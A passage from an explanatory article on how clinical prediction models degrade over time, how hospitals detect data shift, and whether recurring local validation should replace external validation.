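The age of a model also affected which kind was best. In a random split of the colon and lung cancer data, a neural network had the highest AUROC. On later patients, logistic regression did better than the neural network after five years for colon cancer and four years for lung cancer. In MIMIC-IV, logistic regression was best from the start.

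AUROC in MIMIC-IV stayed fairly stable whichever years Zhou and colleagues trained on, which fits the small drop in mortality-prediction performance that Guo and colleagues had found. But Zhou and colleagues assigned each patient to the middle year of a three-year group, which they note may have smoothed out sudden changes.

A larger study has since compared these options on multi-hospital records. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, predicted suicide attempts within a year among psychiatric patients at Mass General Brigham, using records from 2005 to 2021. They measured ageing as the share of a model's advantage over chance that it loses:

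Loss = (AUROC of new model − AUROC of old model) / (AUROC of new model − 0.5)

Both models are tested on data from the same year. If a new model scores 0.80 and an old one 0.77, the old one has lost 0.03 of a possible 0.30, or 10%.

| Training method | AUROC, trained and tested on the same year | AUROC in 2020, trained on earlier years | Loss after eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.881 | 7.7% |
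| All years pooled | 0.800 | 0.846 | 12.1% |
| Latest year only | 0.763 | 0.829 | over 17% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 0.808 | 5.2% |

The first two columns of scores average over different years, so they can't be compared with each other. Models trained on pooled data from all past years did better than models trained on only the latest year, both immediately and later. But the pooled models still got worse as their training data got older. On patients from 2020, a pooled model scored 0.888 if its data ran to 2019 and 0.824 if its data ended in 2015, the year of the switch to ICD-10.

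Maximin, one of the older robust methods, fits a model to each year and combines the models to do as well as possible in the worst case. Its performance declined least over time, but mainly because it was lower to begin with. Its AUROC in 2020 was the lowest of any method in the table.

ADAPT, the researchers' own method, is a less cautious version of the same idea. It also fits a model to each year, then considers weighted mixtures of the old models and the current one. It discards mixtures that predict poorly for held-out current patients and treats the rest as plausible futures. It then chooses the model whose worst performance across those futures is best. From earlier years, it needs only the models' parameters, not the patients' records, which helps when privacy rules prevent sharing.

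ADAPT also had the highest average AUROC (0.800, compared with 0.771 for pooling) when the researchers applied models from Mass General Brigham to patients seen at Duke in 2020. The result is encouraging, but the team that designed the method also chose the comparisons, and they tested it on only one outcome. ADAPT also relies on the future resembling some mixture of the past, so Xiong and colleagues concede that an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic, would need other measures.

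### Foundation models for coded records

Pretraining is another way to use large amounts of old data. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) pretrained models on the coded records of up to 1.8 million patients, with 382 million recorded events. They treated each patient's record as a sequence of days, each with codes for diagnoses, tests, procedures and drugs. The model learned to predict the next day's codes from those of earlier days. They then used the model's summary of each patient as the input to a simple logistic regression for each outcome.

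They compared this with a logistic regression that used the codes directly. For outcomes where AUROC declined noticeably over time, it fell by an average of 3% after five to nine years with the best type of foundation model and 7% with the codes alone. The foundation models also generally ranked patients better to begin with, and more pretraining data improved their performance and robustness.

Pretraining may not explain all of the foundation models' advantage. The models received the broader categories of each code as well as the code itself, so some information could remain usable after detailed coding changed, much as Nestor and colleagues' concepts did after the change of record system. In smaller experiments, with about 29,000 patients for pretraining, networks of the same design often did about as well when the team trained them directly on the outcome. For death and readmission, the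 foundation models in those experiments were also less well calibrated in the latest years than the simple regression, so a model that ranks patients better may still need recalibration.

### Measuring shift in MIMIC-IV without a model

If changes in the data reliably accompany changes in performance, a hospital could look for data changes without waiting for performance to change. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, examined this link in 239,246 MIMIC-IV admissions, 2.9% of which ended in death. Their inputs were demographics and broad groups of diagnosis and procedure codes.

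They first calculated how much the data distribution differed between each pair of years, then placed the years on a map with similar years close together. Separately, they trained a model on each of the 12 years to predict death in hospital, tested each model on all 12 years, and made a second map from the scores. On both maps the years formed two clusters, one before and one after the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10. Models usually did better when the training and test years were on the same side of the switch. The death rate, P(Y), stayed about the same, so a change in it can't explain this pattern.

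The break remained even though the researchers had already merged old and new codes into shared groups. Unlike the two item numbers for heart rate, old and new diagnosis codes often don't correspond exactly, and clinicians may use them differently. Grouping therefore works best when only the name of a measurement has changed.

Statistical tests confirmed that the clusters on the two maps matched, with nearly all p-values below 0.05. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because neighbouring years resemble each other, so the 12 years are not 12 independent observations, and almost any two things that change over a decade could divide it into similar halves. The study therefore shows that one large, known coding change affected both the data and the models, but not that the method would predict the harm from a smaller or unfamiliar change.

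The three-year date groups add more uncertainty. Fernández-Narro and colleagues assigned each admission to a single year, which could be wrong by a year in either direction. The break appeared around 2014, although hospitals switched codes in October 2015. They repeated the analysis with the original groups and reached the same main conclusions. Even so, the dates in MIMIC-IV are too coarse to show in which month a model began to fail.

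### Models that kept their ranking ability

Many models continue to rank patients well for years. A recent example is SleepFM, a foundation model that predicts disease from a night's recording of brain activity, heartbeat, muscle activity and breathing. Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues trained it only on data from before 2020 and tested it on Stanford patients from 2020 onwards (*A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, 2026).

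When ranking the later patients by risk, the model scored 0.83 for death, 0.80 for heart failure and 0.83 for dementia. On patients from the earlier period, it scored 0.84 for death, 0.80 to 0.83 for heart failure and 0.85 to 0.87 for dementia, depending on the measure. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge some decline over time, but it was small for these three outcomes. Signals recorded directly from the body may be less affected by changes in coding and documentation than the inputs of most hospital models. The later patients also had less time to develop a disease, so the test provides little evidence about long-term predictions.

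Models that use ordinary hospital records can also keep performing well over time. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues trained models to predict sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals and tested them on later years, up to 2021. AUROC did not differ significantly between years for any of the six models. Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus, a health software company.

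Calibration did change for sepsis at both hospitals and for delirium at one, but not for kidney injury. The researchers suggest kidney injury differed because they identified it from laboratory values, and sepsis and delirium from diagnosis codes, which depend on coding policy.

The sepsis model also raised more alerts at the community hospital in Nürtingen, flagging 11.9% of patients in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021. The share of patients with sepsis was 1.7% in both years, so the model flagged about seven patients for every one with sepsis in 2018 and about ten in 2021. The rise began before the pandemic. Staff had been recording more observations per patient, which probably gave the model more occasions to raise an alert. At the other hospital, a heart and diabetes centre, the number of observations also grew but the alert rate stayed the same.

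Cabanillas Silva and colleagues concluded that the models remained just as useful, because their net benefit had not changed significantly. Net benefit is the share of patients correctly flagged minus a penalty for false alarms, and the penalty depends on the alert threshold. The sepsis threshold in Nürtingen was a risk of 2.67%, which makes one correct alert count as much as about 36 false ones, so even a large rise in false alarms hardly affects net benefit. Nurses who answer the alerts might weigh false alarms against correct ones differently.

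In *Validation is not enough*, a study of several AI systems in clinical use, calibration also worsened before AUROC did, and AUROC often stayed acceptable for long periods. The decline in calibration was more closely associated with missing inputs, delayed data and changes in the available inputs than with patients' demographics or the prevalence of the outcome. These are only associations, but they fit what happened in Boston in 2008, when the records changed much more abruptly than the patients did. A hospital can count missing inputs the day they go missing, but it has to wait for patients' outcomes to check calibration.

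## Finding harmful shifts in a group of Canadian hospitals

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether changes in a model's outputs could warn of a problem before patients' outcomes are known. The study used more than a decade of records from seven Toronto hospitals, so it could examine differences between sites and between years with the same method.

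The records covered 143,049 patients on general medicine wards at five academic and two community hospitals from January 2010 to August 2020. The model was an LSTM, one of the network types that Nestor and colleagues had tested in Boston. It used 91 inputs, including laboratory results, blood transfusions and imaging reports, and estimated every 24 hours whether the patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. To imitate real use, the researchers trained it on patients from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on patients from 2019 and 2020.

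They also planned comparisons between a source group, on which they trained a model, and a target group that might differ from it. Some concerned the patients' age, their sex, and whether they came from a nursing home or another acute-care hospital. Others concerned the type of hospital, the COVID-19 pandemic, and three changes in laboratory testing. Two hospitals had switched to a more sensitive troponin test in February 2015, and another had changed how often it ordered BNP, a marker of heart failure, and D-dimer, a marker of blood clots.

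### How the detector works

The detector compares a fixed model's predicted risks for past patients with its predicted risks for current patients. Subasri and colleagues chose this design after testing several designs on artificial changes, such as random noise added to the inputs.

The comparison uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much more alike patients are within each group than between the groups:

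MMD² = average k(past, past) + average k(current, current) − 2 × average k(past, current)

Here k is the similarity of two patients' outputs, a and b. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/σ), which is 1 for identical outputs and approaches 0 as the difference between them grows. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) set σ to the median distance between pairs of patients, with both groups pooled.

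Suppose three past patients have predicted risks of 5%, 10% and 15%, and three current patients have 30%, 35% and 40%. The median distance is 0.20. The average similarity is 0.98 within each group and 0.73 between them, so MMD² is 0.98 + 0.98 − 2 × 0.73, or 0.50.

A permutation test then checks how often chance would produce a value this large. It pools the six patients, divides them into two groups of three in every possible way, and recalculates MMD² each time. Of the 20 ways to choose which three count as past patients, only the real division and the same division with the labels swapped reach 0.50. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. Six patients are too few to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, even though every current patient has a higher risk than every past patient. With four similarly separated patients in each group, the p-value would be 2/70, or about 0.03.

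Nothing in this calculation requires the patients' outcomes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, proved that outputs are enough when only prevalence has changed, provided that the model has some ability to distinguish the sick from the well. The outputs can even reveal the new prevalence. The model with sensitivity 0.60 and specificity 0.90 in the first section's example flagged 11% of patients at one hospital and 13.5% at the other. Working backwards:

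Prevalence = (share flagged − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10)

This gives 2% and 7%, the true figures. The result would be wrong if the disease also looked different at the second hospital. The assumption that it looks the same seems to matter less when the goal is only to detect a shift. Rabanser and colleagues tested many artificial changes to collections of digits and small photographs, including changes unrelated to prevalence, and found that comparing outputs worked best overall.

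No label-free method can detect a change in P(Y given X) alone, because the data it receives contain no information about that change. For example, if a new drug halves deaths among patients whose records look the same as before, the model's inputs and outputs don't change, but it now predicts twice the true risk. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated changes of this kind, and every label-free measure stayed at exactly zero in every time window.

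A detected shift can also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues note that data change constantly, often with little effect on predictions. They suggest training a second model to tell current patients from past ones, labeling the patients it most confidently identifies as current, and checking the original model's predictions for them. A hospital would then need to review only a few records after each alarm, but a model that does well on these most unusual patients may still do poorly on others.

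### Which shifts appeared in Toronto

| Comparison | Shift detected |
|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | Yes, and larger in younger groups |
| Sex | No |
| Admission from a nursing home or another acute-care hospital | Yes |
| Academic model used at community hospitals | No |
| Community model used at academic hospitals | Yes |
| More sensitive troponin test | No |
| Changes in the number of BNP and D-dimer tests | Yes |
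| COVID-19, whole period | No |
| COVID-19, 14-day windows | Yes, in April 2020 |

The detector found a shift between the two hospital types in only one direction, even though they differ by the same amount in both. It used a different model's outputs for each direction, and an academic model may respond less to whatever sets community patients apart.

The troponin result is also surprising, since Finlayson and colleagues had used new troponin tests as an example of shift. But troponin was one of many inputs, and a detector that compares outputs can detect only changes that affect the predictions. The pandemic result probably reflects dilution, because the first wave and Ontario's lockdown came in April 2020, and those weeks were a small part of the whole period being compared.

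Subasri and colleagues then used the recorded deaths to measure how the detected shifts affected AUROC and AUPRC (roughly the average PPV over all thresholds).

| Shift | Patients | Change in AUROC | Change in AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community model at academic hospitals | 65 and older | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Community model at academic hospitals | Under 65 | +0.07 | −0.26 |
| BNP testing | Nervous system diseases | −0.26 | −0.21 |
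| BNP testing | Mental and neurodevelopmental disorders | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| D-dimer testing | Digestive diseases | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| D-dimer testing | Cancer | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| D-dimer testing | Circulatory diseases | −0.09 | −0.22 |

AUROC for respiratory diseases also fell by 0.12 after the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing. These drops are large, but the testing changes may not have caused all of them. BNP is mainly a test for heart failure, so it isn't obvious why predictions for nervous system diseases would worsen the most. All the BNP and D-dimer changes happened at one hospital, in 2015 and 2018 (the article is inconsistent about which came first), and other things there may have changed in the same years. The researchers calculated their margins of error from five training runs with different random starting weights, so the margins don't include the chance variation from having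 few deaths in a diagnosis group.

The losses followed shifts that the detector had found. They don't show how often performance fell without an alarm.

### Moving a model between hospital types

The researchers compared several ways to prepare a model for a particular hospital. They trained one model on data from all seven hospitals and a separate model for each hospital type. They also finetuned models on the target hospital's data, adjusting only the network's final layer. In further tests, they left out one hospital's data at a time.

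Training a shared model on all seven hospitals raised AUROC by about 0.04 at both types of hospital. Community hospitals did best with a model pretrained only on community hospitals, which raised their AUROC by 0.05, but the difference is well within the variation between training runs. A community hospital would therefore lose little by using the shared model.

Finetuning within a hospital type helped everywhere except hospital 2, which did best when the training data left out hospital 3. Hospitals 2 and 3 differed most in their share of patients in a diagnostic category made up mainly of palliative care patients, where the model was worst at predicting deaths. As with the chest X-rays, adding hospitals to the training set did not always help. Finetuning on increasing amounts of community data also steadily worsened performance at academic hospitals, so a model finetuned for one hospital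 may not suit a neighbouring hospital's patients.

### Updating the model after an alarm

Subasri and colleagues replayed the period from March 2019 to August 2020 day by day, comparing outputs over a moving 14-day window. When the detector found a shift, they updated the model on recent patients. The best version of this procedure tested 1,000 encounters for a shift at a p-value threshold of 0.01, updated the model every 120 days and trained it on the previous 60 days of data. Longer training made the model lose what it had learned from earlier patients.

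The detector works without outcome data, but updating the model requires it. Death records arrive with a delay, which is one reason the researchers used up to 60 days of data.

During the pandemic, the updated model did better than one left unchanged. The article reports an AUROC gain of 0.44, which is hard to believe because the unchanged model would then have scored at most 0.56, while the AUROCs reported for the main diagnosis groups were between 0.75 and 0.87. The figure may be a misprint. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed the years 2018 to 2023 in an emergency department. Retraining every six months raised the mean AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better (0.892).

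Updating after alarms also did better than updating on a fixed schedule. But the fixed schedules ranged from every 7 to every 60 days, while 120 days worked best with alarms, so part of the advantage may have come from updating less often. The researchers also seem to have chosen the best settings using results from the same 18 months, which would make the gain look larger than a hospital could expect in future.

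### When monitoring and performance disagree

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from Trillium Health Partners, which runs two of the seven hospitals in the Toronto study. Their model detected 14 types of finding. Its average AUROC barely changed when COVID-19 arrived, but a method that combined the model's outputs with features of the images detected a shift after some delay.

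The stable AUROC doesn't prove that the model was safe. COVID-19 wasn't one of the model's 14 findings, and software had extracted the labels from radiology reports, which the pandemic may also have changed. Performance checks can also miss a change in the mix of patients. Suppose a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women every month, and the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women. The measured error rate is 9.2%. If women later make up 90% of the hospital's patients, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the monthly check still gives 9.2% unless someone changes the sample. Kore and colleagues recommend monitoring the data partly to catch such changes.

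The detector needed many images. With 500 in each group, it did not detect even a large artificial increase in male patients, and with 4,000 it needed an increase of 40%. A small hospital could take months to collect 4,000 chest X-rays. Sensitivity also varied with patients' age. An extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the detector, but it took an extra 30% of patients over 65.

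An experiment from October 2026 shows more clearly that a detectable shift can be harmless. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal features of two chest X-ray models in directions that the final layer ignores, so that no prediction changed. A detector that monitored the features raised an alarm in all six tests, and one that monitored the outputs raised none.

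In two other models, Badea and colleagues shifted the outputs directly. This worsened the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The feature detector missed all six of these changes, while the output detector caught the four larger ones.

Across 30 changes applied to the images, such as blur and altered brightness, the shift in average predicted probability best predicted how much the Brier score would worsen. Monitoring the features worked better for predicting losses in AUROC. A hospital that cares about both would need more than one monitor. However, the image changes were computer-generated, and the first two models fell short of the researchers' own minimum standard for ranking patients.

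A risk score for American veterans shows how easily monitoring can miss a real drop in performance during use. The score estimates the chance of hospitalisation or death within 90 days, and the VA health system treats patients in the top tenth as high risk. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) followed the score in 7.2 million veterans in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*.

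| | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Patients with the outcome | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Sensitivity | 48% | 48% |
| PPV | 18.3% | 14.3% |

AUROC also stayed stable, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC and the average prediction would have missed an increase of about 18,000 false positives.

Monitoring the inputs would have raised an alarm, since 19 of them had changed markedly, mostly during the pandemic. But investigating those changes would probably not have explained the fall in PPV, which was just as large when Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the inputs they suspected. The cause seems to be a lower outcome rate. The VA always flags the same share of patients, so with sensitivity unchanged, PPV falls in proportion to the outcome rate. That rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, which accounts for nearly the whole loss.

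### When clinicians act on the alerts

Once a model is in use, even complete outcome data can make it look less accurate than it is, because treatment prompted by its alerts can prevent the outcomes it predicted. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 30 of those 100 would deteriorate, as would 20 of the 900 it doesn't flag. Its true PPV is 30% and its sensitivity is 30/50, or 60%. If the alerts lead to treatment that prevents deterioration in 15 of the 30, the records show a PPV of 15% and a sensitivity of 15/35, or 43%. More effective treatment would lower both figures further.

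Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. When a model raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, measured sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and PPV about 65% below, although the model itself had not changed. They propose adding back the prevented cases:

True PPV = observed PPV + (cases prevented / number of alerts)

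In the example, this is 15% + 15/100, or 30%. The hospital has to estimate the number of prevented cases, because it can't count them directly. It does this from how much the treatment reduces risk and how many more patients receive it since the model arrived. The estimate of the treatment's effect can be wrong if sicker patients are more likely to be treated and the records don't fully show how sick they are. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it wouldn't apply directly to a model like Toronto's, which makes a new prediction every day.

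A model's predictions can also change care in ways that make the model appear more accurate than it is. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses a mortality model as its example of such a self-fulfilling prediction. If a high predicted risk of death leads a team to give less aggressive treatment, more of the flagged patients may die, as the model predicted.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyses what happens when a hospital repeatedly retrains a model on outcomes that its own predictions have changed. For example, suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat anyone who scores above 20%. The first model scores these patients at 40%, so doctors treat them and the recorded risk falls to 10%. The second model, trained on those outcomes, scores them at 10%,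 so doctors stop treating them and the risk returns to 40%. The scores keep alternating between 40% and 10% indefinitely as the model is retrained.

If doctors respond more gradually, the scores settle. Suppose treatment lowers the risk by half the score. Successive models then give 40%, 20%, 30% and 25%, approaching 27%. That figure is accurate only while doctors keep treating patients because of it. A doctor who took it as the risk without treatment would underestimate that risk.

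The Toronto study avoided this problem because it replayed old records, and no clinician had seen the predictions. A hospital that used its method on a live model would not have this protection, because every update that an alarm triggers uses the outcomes, even though the detector's comparison does not. Subasri and colleagues list feedback loops among the risks of continual updating.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) examines one remedy, which is to monitor only patients who received standard care. But as clinicians come to trust a model, fewer high-risk patients remain in that group. Liley and colleagues discuss another option, which is to keep a group of patients for whom the hospital doesn't use the score and train the next model on their data. This gives the cleanest data if the hospital chooses these patients at random. Ansari and colleagues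 object that withholding alerts could put those patients at risk once the alerts have become part of normal care.

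## The proposal to replace external validation with repeated local testing

A drift detector can show that a hospital's patients have changed, but the hospital still has to check how well its model works for them. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues from Stanford, Oxford and Duke propose making this check the main test of a medical AI model. They object to the usual practice of judging a model by its results on data from other sites, and want every hospital to test a model on its own data before using it and at intervals afterwards.

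### The argument and the steps

In the standard sequence, researchers follow external validation with a study of whether the model helps patients. They rarely do that study, so hospitals end up deciding whether to use the model based on the external test. Youssef and colleagues consider it a poor basis for the decision. Researchers often choose an outside dataset because it is available, not because it resembles the hospitals that will use the model. The result describes one place and period, while companies sell the same model to many hospitals. A good AUROC elsewhere also doesn't show that a model will be useful, because its usefulness depends on what local staff do with its predictions.

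They also argue that some models shouldn't be expected to work equally well everywhere. Many models use "operational inputs", which describe how a hospital delivers care, such as when doctors order a test. They would question how a readmission model could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, given how much the patients, care and records differ. Their longer preprint, *All models are local* (2023), cites a test of a mortality model at 179 American facilities, where differences in the data significantly affected performance.

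The preprint concludes that external validation is insufficient and "may not even be necessary". The published article still has "replaced" in its title, but its text claims only that external validation is insufficient, which hardly anyone in this debate disputes.

They propose the following steps:

1. The hospital tests the model on its own past records.
2. It runs the model in silent mode, which means that the model makes predictions for current patients without influencing their care, and the hospital compares the predictions with what happened.
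3. It finetunes the model on the data from the silent period.
4. It puts the model into use, keeps testing it, and updates it when performance falls.

A hospital without past records can start with silent mode. Youssef and colleagues argue that a small amount of local data can be enough for finetuning. They cite their own COVID-19 study, in which finetuning a general model of patient deterioration needed only data from the first few weeks of the pandemic. Repeated local testing comes from machine learning operations (MLOps), the practice in other industries of continually monitoring and updating models in use.

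The proposal leaves some practical problems open. If a hospital finetunes a model on all the data it collected in silent mode, it has no unused data to test the new model on. It would have to hold some data back or run a second silent period. Youssef and colleagues also don't specify how often to repeat the test or how large a drop in performance should prompt an update. They list measuring clinical usefulness as an advantage of local testing, but a hospital can't measure it in silent mode because nobody acts on the predictions. Once staff act on them, treatment changes the outcomes and distorts the measured accuracy, as Ansari and colleagues' simulation showed.

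### Two related arguments

Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care*, had already argued that working everywhere is the wrong goal for many models. They imagine a large hospital that builds a model to predict which patients will catch a contagious bowel infection. A study there shows that it helps staff prevent outbreaks. The model performs poorly at a rural partner hospital, because the large hospital has a programme to control antibiotic use and the rural one doesn't. Futoma and colleagues see no reason for the large hospital to stop using the model. But its staff should know that the model depends on the antibiotic programme, so that they can update the model if the programme ends.

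They also give an example of a model that can't be separated from local practice. Many deaths in intensive care follow a decision by doctors and families to stop treatment. A model that predicts these deaths is largely predicting who will have treatment withdrawn, which depends on patients' wishes and on how a hospital makes such decisions.

Futoma and colleagues also claim that demanding good results everywhere often produces mediocre results at many sites. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026), a study of intensive-care predictions, simple models trained only on local data often did better than complex ones trained elsewhere. But in Toronto, training one model on data from all seven hospitals improved performance at both academic and community hospitals.

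Van Calster and colleagues distrust a single external test for a different reason. They argue that performance varies so much between places and periods that no model is ever simply "validated". Besides the differences between centres described in the first section, they cite 27 studies of models that predict delirium. These studies identified delirium in about ten ways, from questionnaires to a review of old charts, so the recorded rate varied widely. Clinicians differ too. When eight radiologists rated the same 100 scans for signs that a liver cancer had invaded small blood vessels, the AUROC of their ratings ranged from 0.60 to 0.74. Even within one hospital, a model that used such ratings would perform differently depending on which radiologist was on duty.

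Youssef and colleagues cite this work in support of their proposal, but Van Calster and colleagues want more external validation. They also recommend a local test before use and monitoring afterwards. They object to treating one external test as enough to call a model valid. They see no scientific basis for calling a model valid because its AUROC exceeds 0.7, and they warn that journals that insist on an external test may encourage researchers to report only a favourable one. They say good results from tens of varied sites would be "important and reassuring" but would not guarantee good performance at the next site.

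### What tests at other hospitals add

Repeated local testing can miss a model's reliance on a shortcut, because a shortcut that works at a hospital also works in that hospital's own tests. A pneumonia model at Mount Sinai that relied on the difference between ward and emergency X-rays could pass every local test until the hospital changed its machines. A test at a hospital with different machines could expose the problem much earlier. Investigators discovered that Futoma and colleagues' infection model depended on the antibiotic programme, and they did so only because the model failed at the second hospital.

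A model that relies on a shortcut can pass a local test and still be unsafe for guiding treatment. Futoma and colleagues point out that information about local practice is often highly predictive, and using it does no harm in a model that forecasts how many beds a hospital will need, as long as it keeps working. But they also mention a well-known case in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients because they received more intensive care. A model trained on such records learns that asthma lowers the risk, and it would pass a local test. If doctors then used it to decide who could safely go home, they might discharge some of the patients who most needed care.

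A test at another hospital might also miss this error, because doctors there probably treat these patients more intensively too. To find the error, someone has to examine what the model relies on, as with chest tubes and collapsed lungs.

Researchers can also use external tests to answer questions that a single site could not answer in a reasonable time. Collins and colleagues describe an independent British test of QRISK2 and the Framingham score, which both estimate the risk of heart disease. The Framingham score, which the national guidelines body recommended at the time, was systematically miscalibrated and had no net benefit at the treatment thresholds then in use. Because both scores predict risk over ten years, a general practice testing them in silent mode would have waited a decade, and would probably still have seen too few heart attacks among its patients to be sure of the result.

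A hospital can't run a model in silent mode until it has obtained and installed it, so it needs evidence from elsewhere when deciding whether to buy. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of T-MACS, a model developed in Manchester that identifies heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. If T-MACS performed similarly at many British hospitals, a British hospital that hadn't tested it could have some confidence in it. Researchers have also tested T-MACS in Australia and New Zealand, but those results would offer the British hospital little evidence.

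Sperrin and colleagues call the difference between the patients a model was tested on and the patients it is intended for a "validation gap", and suggest ways to estimate its effect. One is to train a second model to tell the two groups apart, which shows how different they are. Another is to reweight the test results to match the intended patients. Suppose a sepsis model catches 80% of cases among surgical patients and 50% among cancer patients. At the hospital that tested it, surgical patients make up 80% of sepsis cases and cancer patients 20%, so its overall sensitivity is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%. At a hospital buying the model, surgical patients make up 40% of cases and cancer patients 60%, so its expected sensitivity is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%.

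This estimate assumes that the model works equally well for each type of patient at both hospitals. In the preprint, Youssef and colleagues question such assumptions, arguing that there are no validated measures of how similar two populations are, and that two hospitals with similar patients may have very different equipment and procedures. They would therefore require a pilot phase even for a model that had done well at a similar hospital. Their objection shows that reweighting can't replace a local test, but a buyer comparing five products still needs a way to choose which one to pilot.

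Finally, hospitals can learn from one another only if they share their results. Researchers compared nine hospitals and found that the Epic sepsis model tended to do worse at those with sicker patients, a pattern no single hospital could have found alone. *RAISE* (2023), a paper on the safety of AI in radiology, recommends sharing the results of independent tests with regulators, because companies' tests for regulatory clearance are often small and not very diverse.

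Both sides can cite the Epic model as evidence. Youssef and colleagues point to its poor results at new hospitals and Epic's later decision to finetune it at each site. But the 2021 Michigan study that drew attention to the problem was an external test of Epic's model as well as a local test for Michigan, and it affected other hospitals because the researchers published it. It is also unclear how much of version 2's improvement came from local finetuning.

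### Whether hospitals can do the testing

A small hospital may have too few patients for a useful test. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. A hospital that admits 2,000 patients a year, 2% of whom develop the condition, sees 40 cases a year and would need two and a half to five years to collect enough. If it tested the model every year anyway and measured an AUROC of 0.80, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.72 to 0.88. Results from successive years could differ by 0.12 by chance, so the hospital could easily miss a real decline or react to one that hadn't happened.

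Hospitals may also lack the labels needed to check a model's predictions. Zvuloni, Celi and Behar (2023), in *Generalization in medical AI*, expect hospitals to collect data continuously but think they are unlikely to have labels for it consistently. For instance, a hospital testing a pneumonia detector needs radiologists to reread a sample of X-rays each time.

Surveys suggest that most American hospitals do some testing. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports how hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 answered questions about accuracy, bias and monitoring.

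| | Tested at least some models | Tested all or most models | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models had risen since 2023, from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, an earlier study led by its researcher Paige Nong found that 61% of hospitals tested their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. These figures are close to Chang and colleagues' 2023 figures for all or most models, so Nong's team may have counted only hospitals that tested most of their models.

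These answers probably overstate how much local testing hospitals do. Only about half of the hospitals responded, and one person answered for each. The survey also didn't measure how thorough the tests were. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which used the same survey, explains that the question covered tests on data from "their hospital or health system". A small hospital could therefore answer yes because a larger hospital in its system had tested the model. That test would be weak evidence of how the model performs on the small hospital's patients, since the Epic model's performance varied widely even within one network.

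Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), was much more pessimistic than the survey respondents. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) reports that he said AI needs validation in the situation where it is used, but that he didn't know of a single American health system that could do it. He and the respondents may have had different standards in mind, since calculating an AUROC once is much easier than following every model's effect on patients for years.

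Hospitals' resources also vary widely. In 2024, 86% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals, and the system hospitals that used it were also more likely to test it. Healthcare Dive reports that in Nong's study, hospitals with high operating margins and those that built their own models tested more often. The workload is growing, too. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025, and that those reporting any uses had an average of about nine of the 16 in the survey. Testing all nine every year would be a lot of work even for a large hospital.

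Other organisations could do part of the work. Staff interviewed for Health Education England's *Local validation* doubted that every part of the British health service could sustain its own testing, and suggested giving the job to local specialists or central bodies. In the United States, the American Heart Association has set up a laboratory to test models for health systems that can't do so themselves. Fierce Healthcare's *HLTH25* reports that the laboratory searches its data for groups of patients who resemble those of a given health system, and that developers pay for the review. This is still an external test, though on patients similar to the buyer's. It has the same limits as reweighting, because equipment and procedures may differ even when the patients are similar.

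### Where the two sides agree

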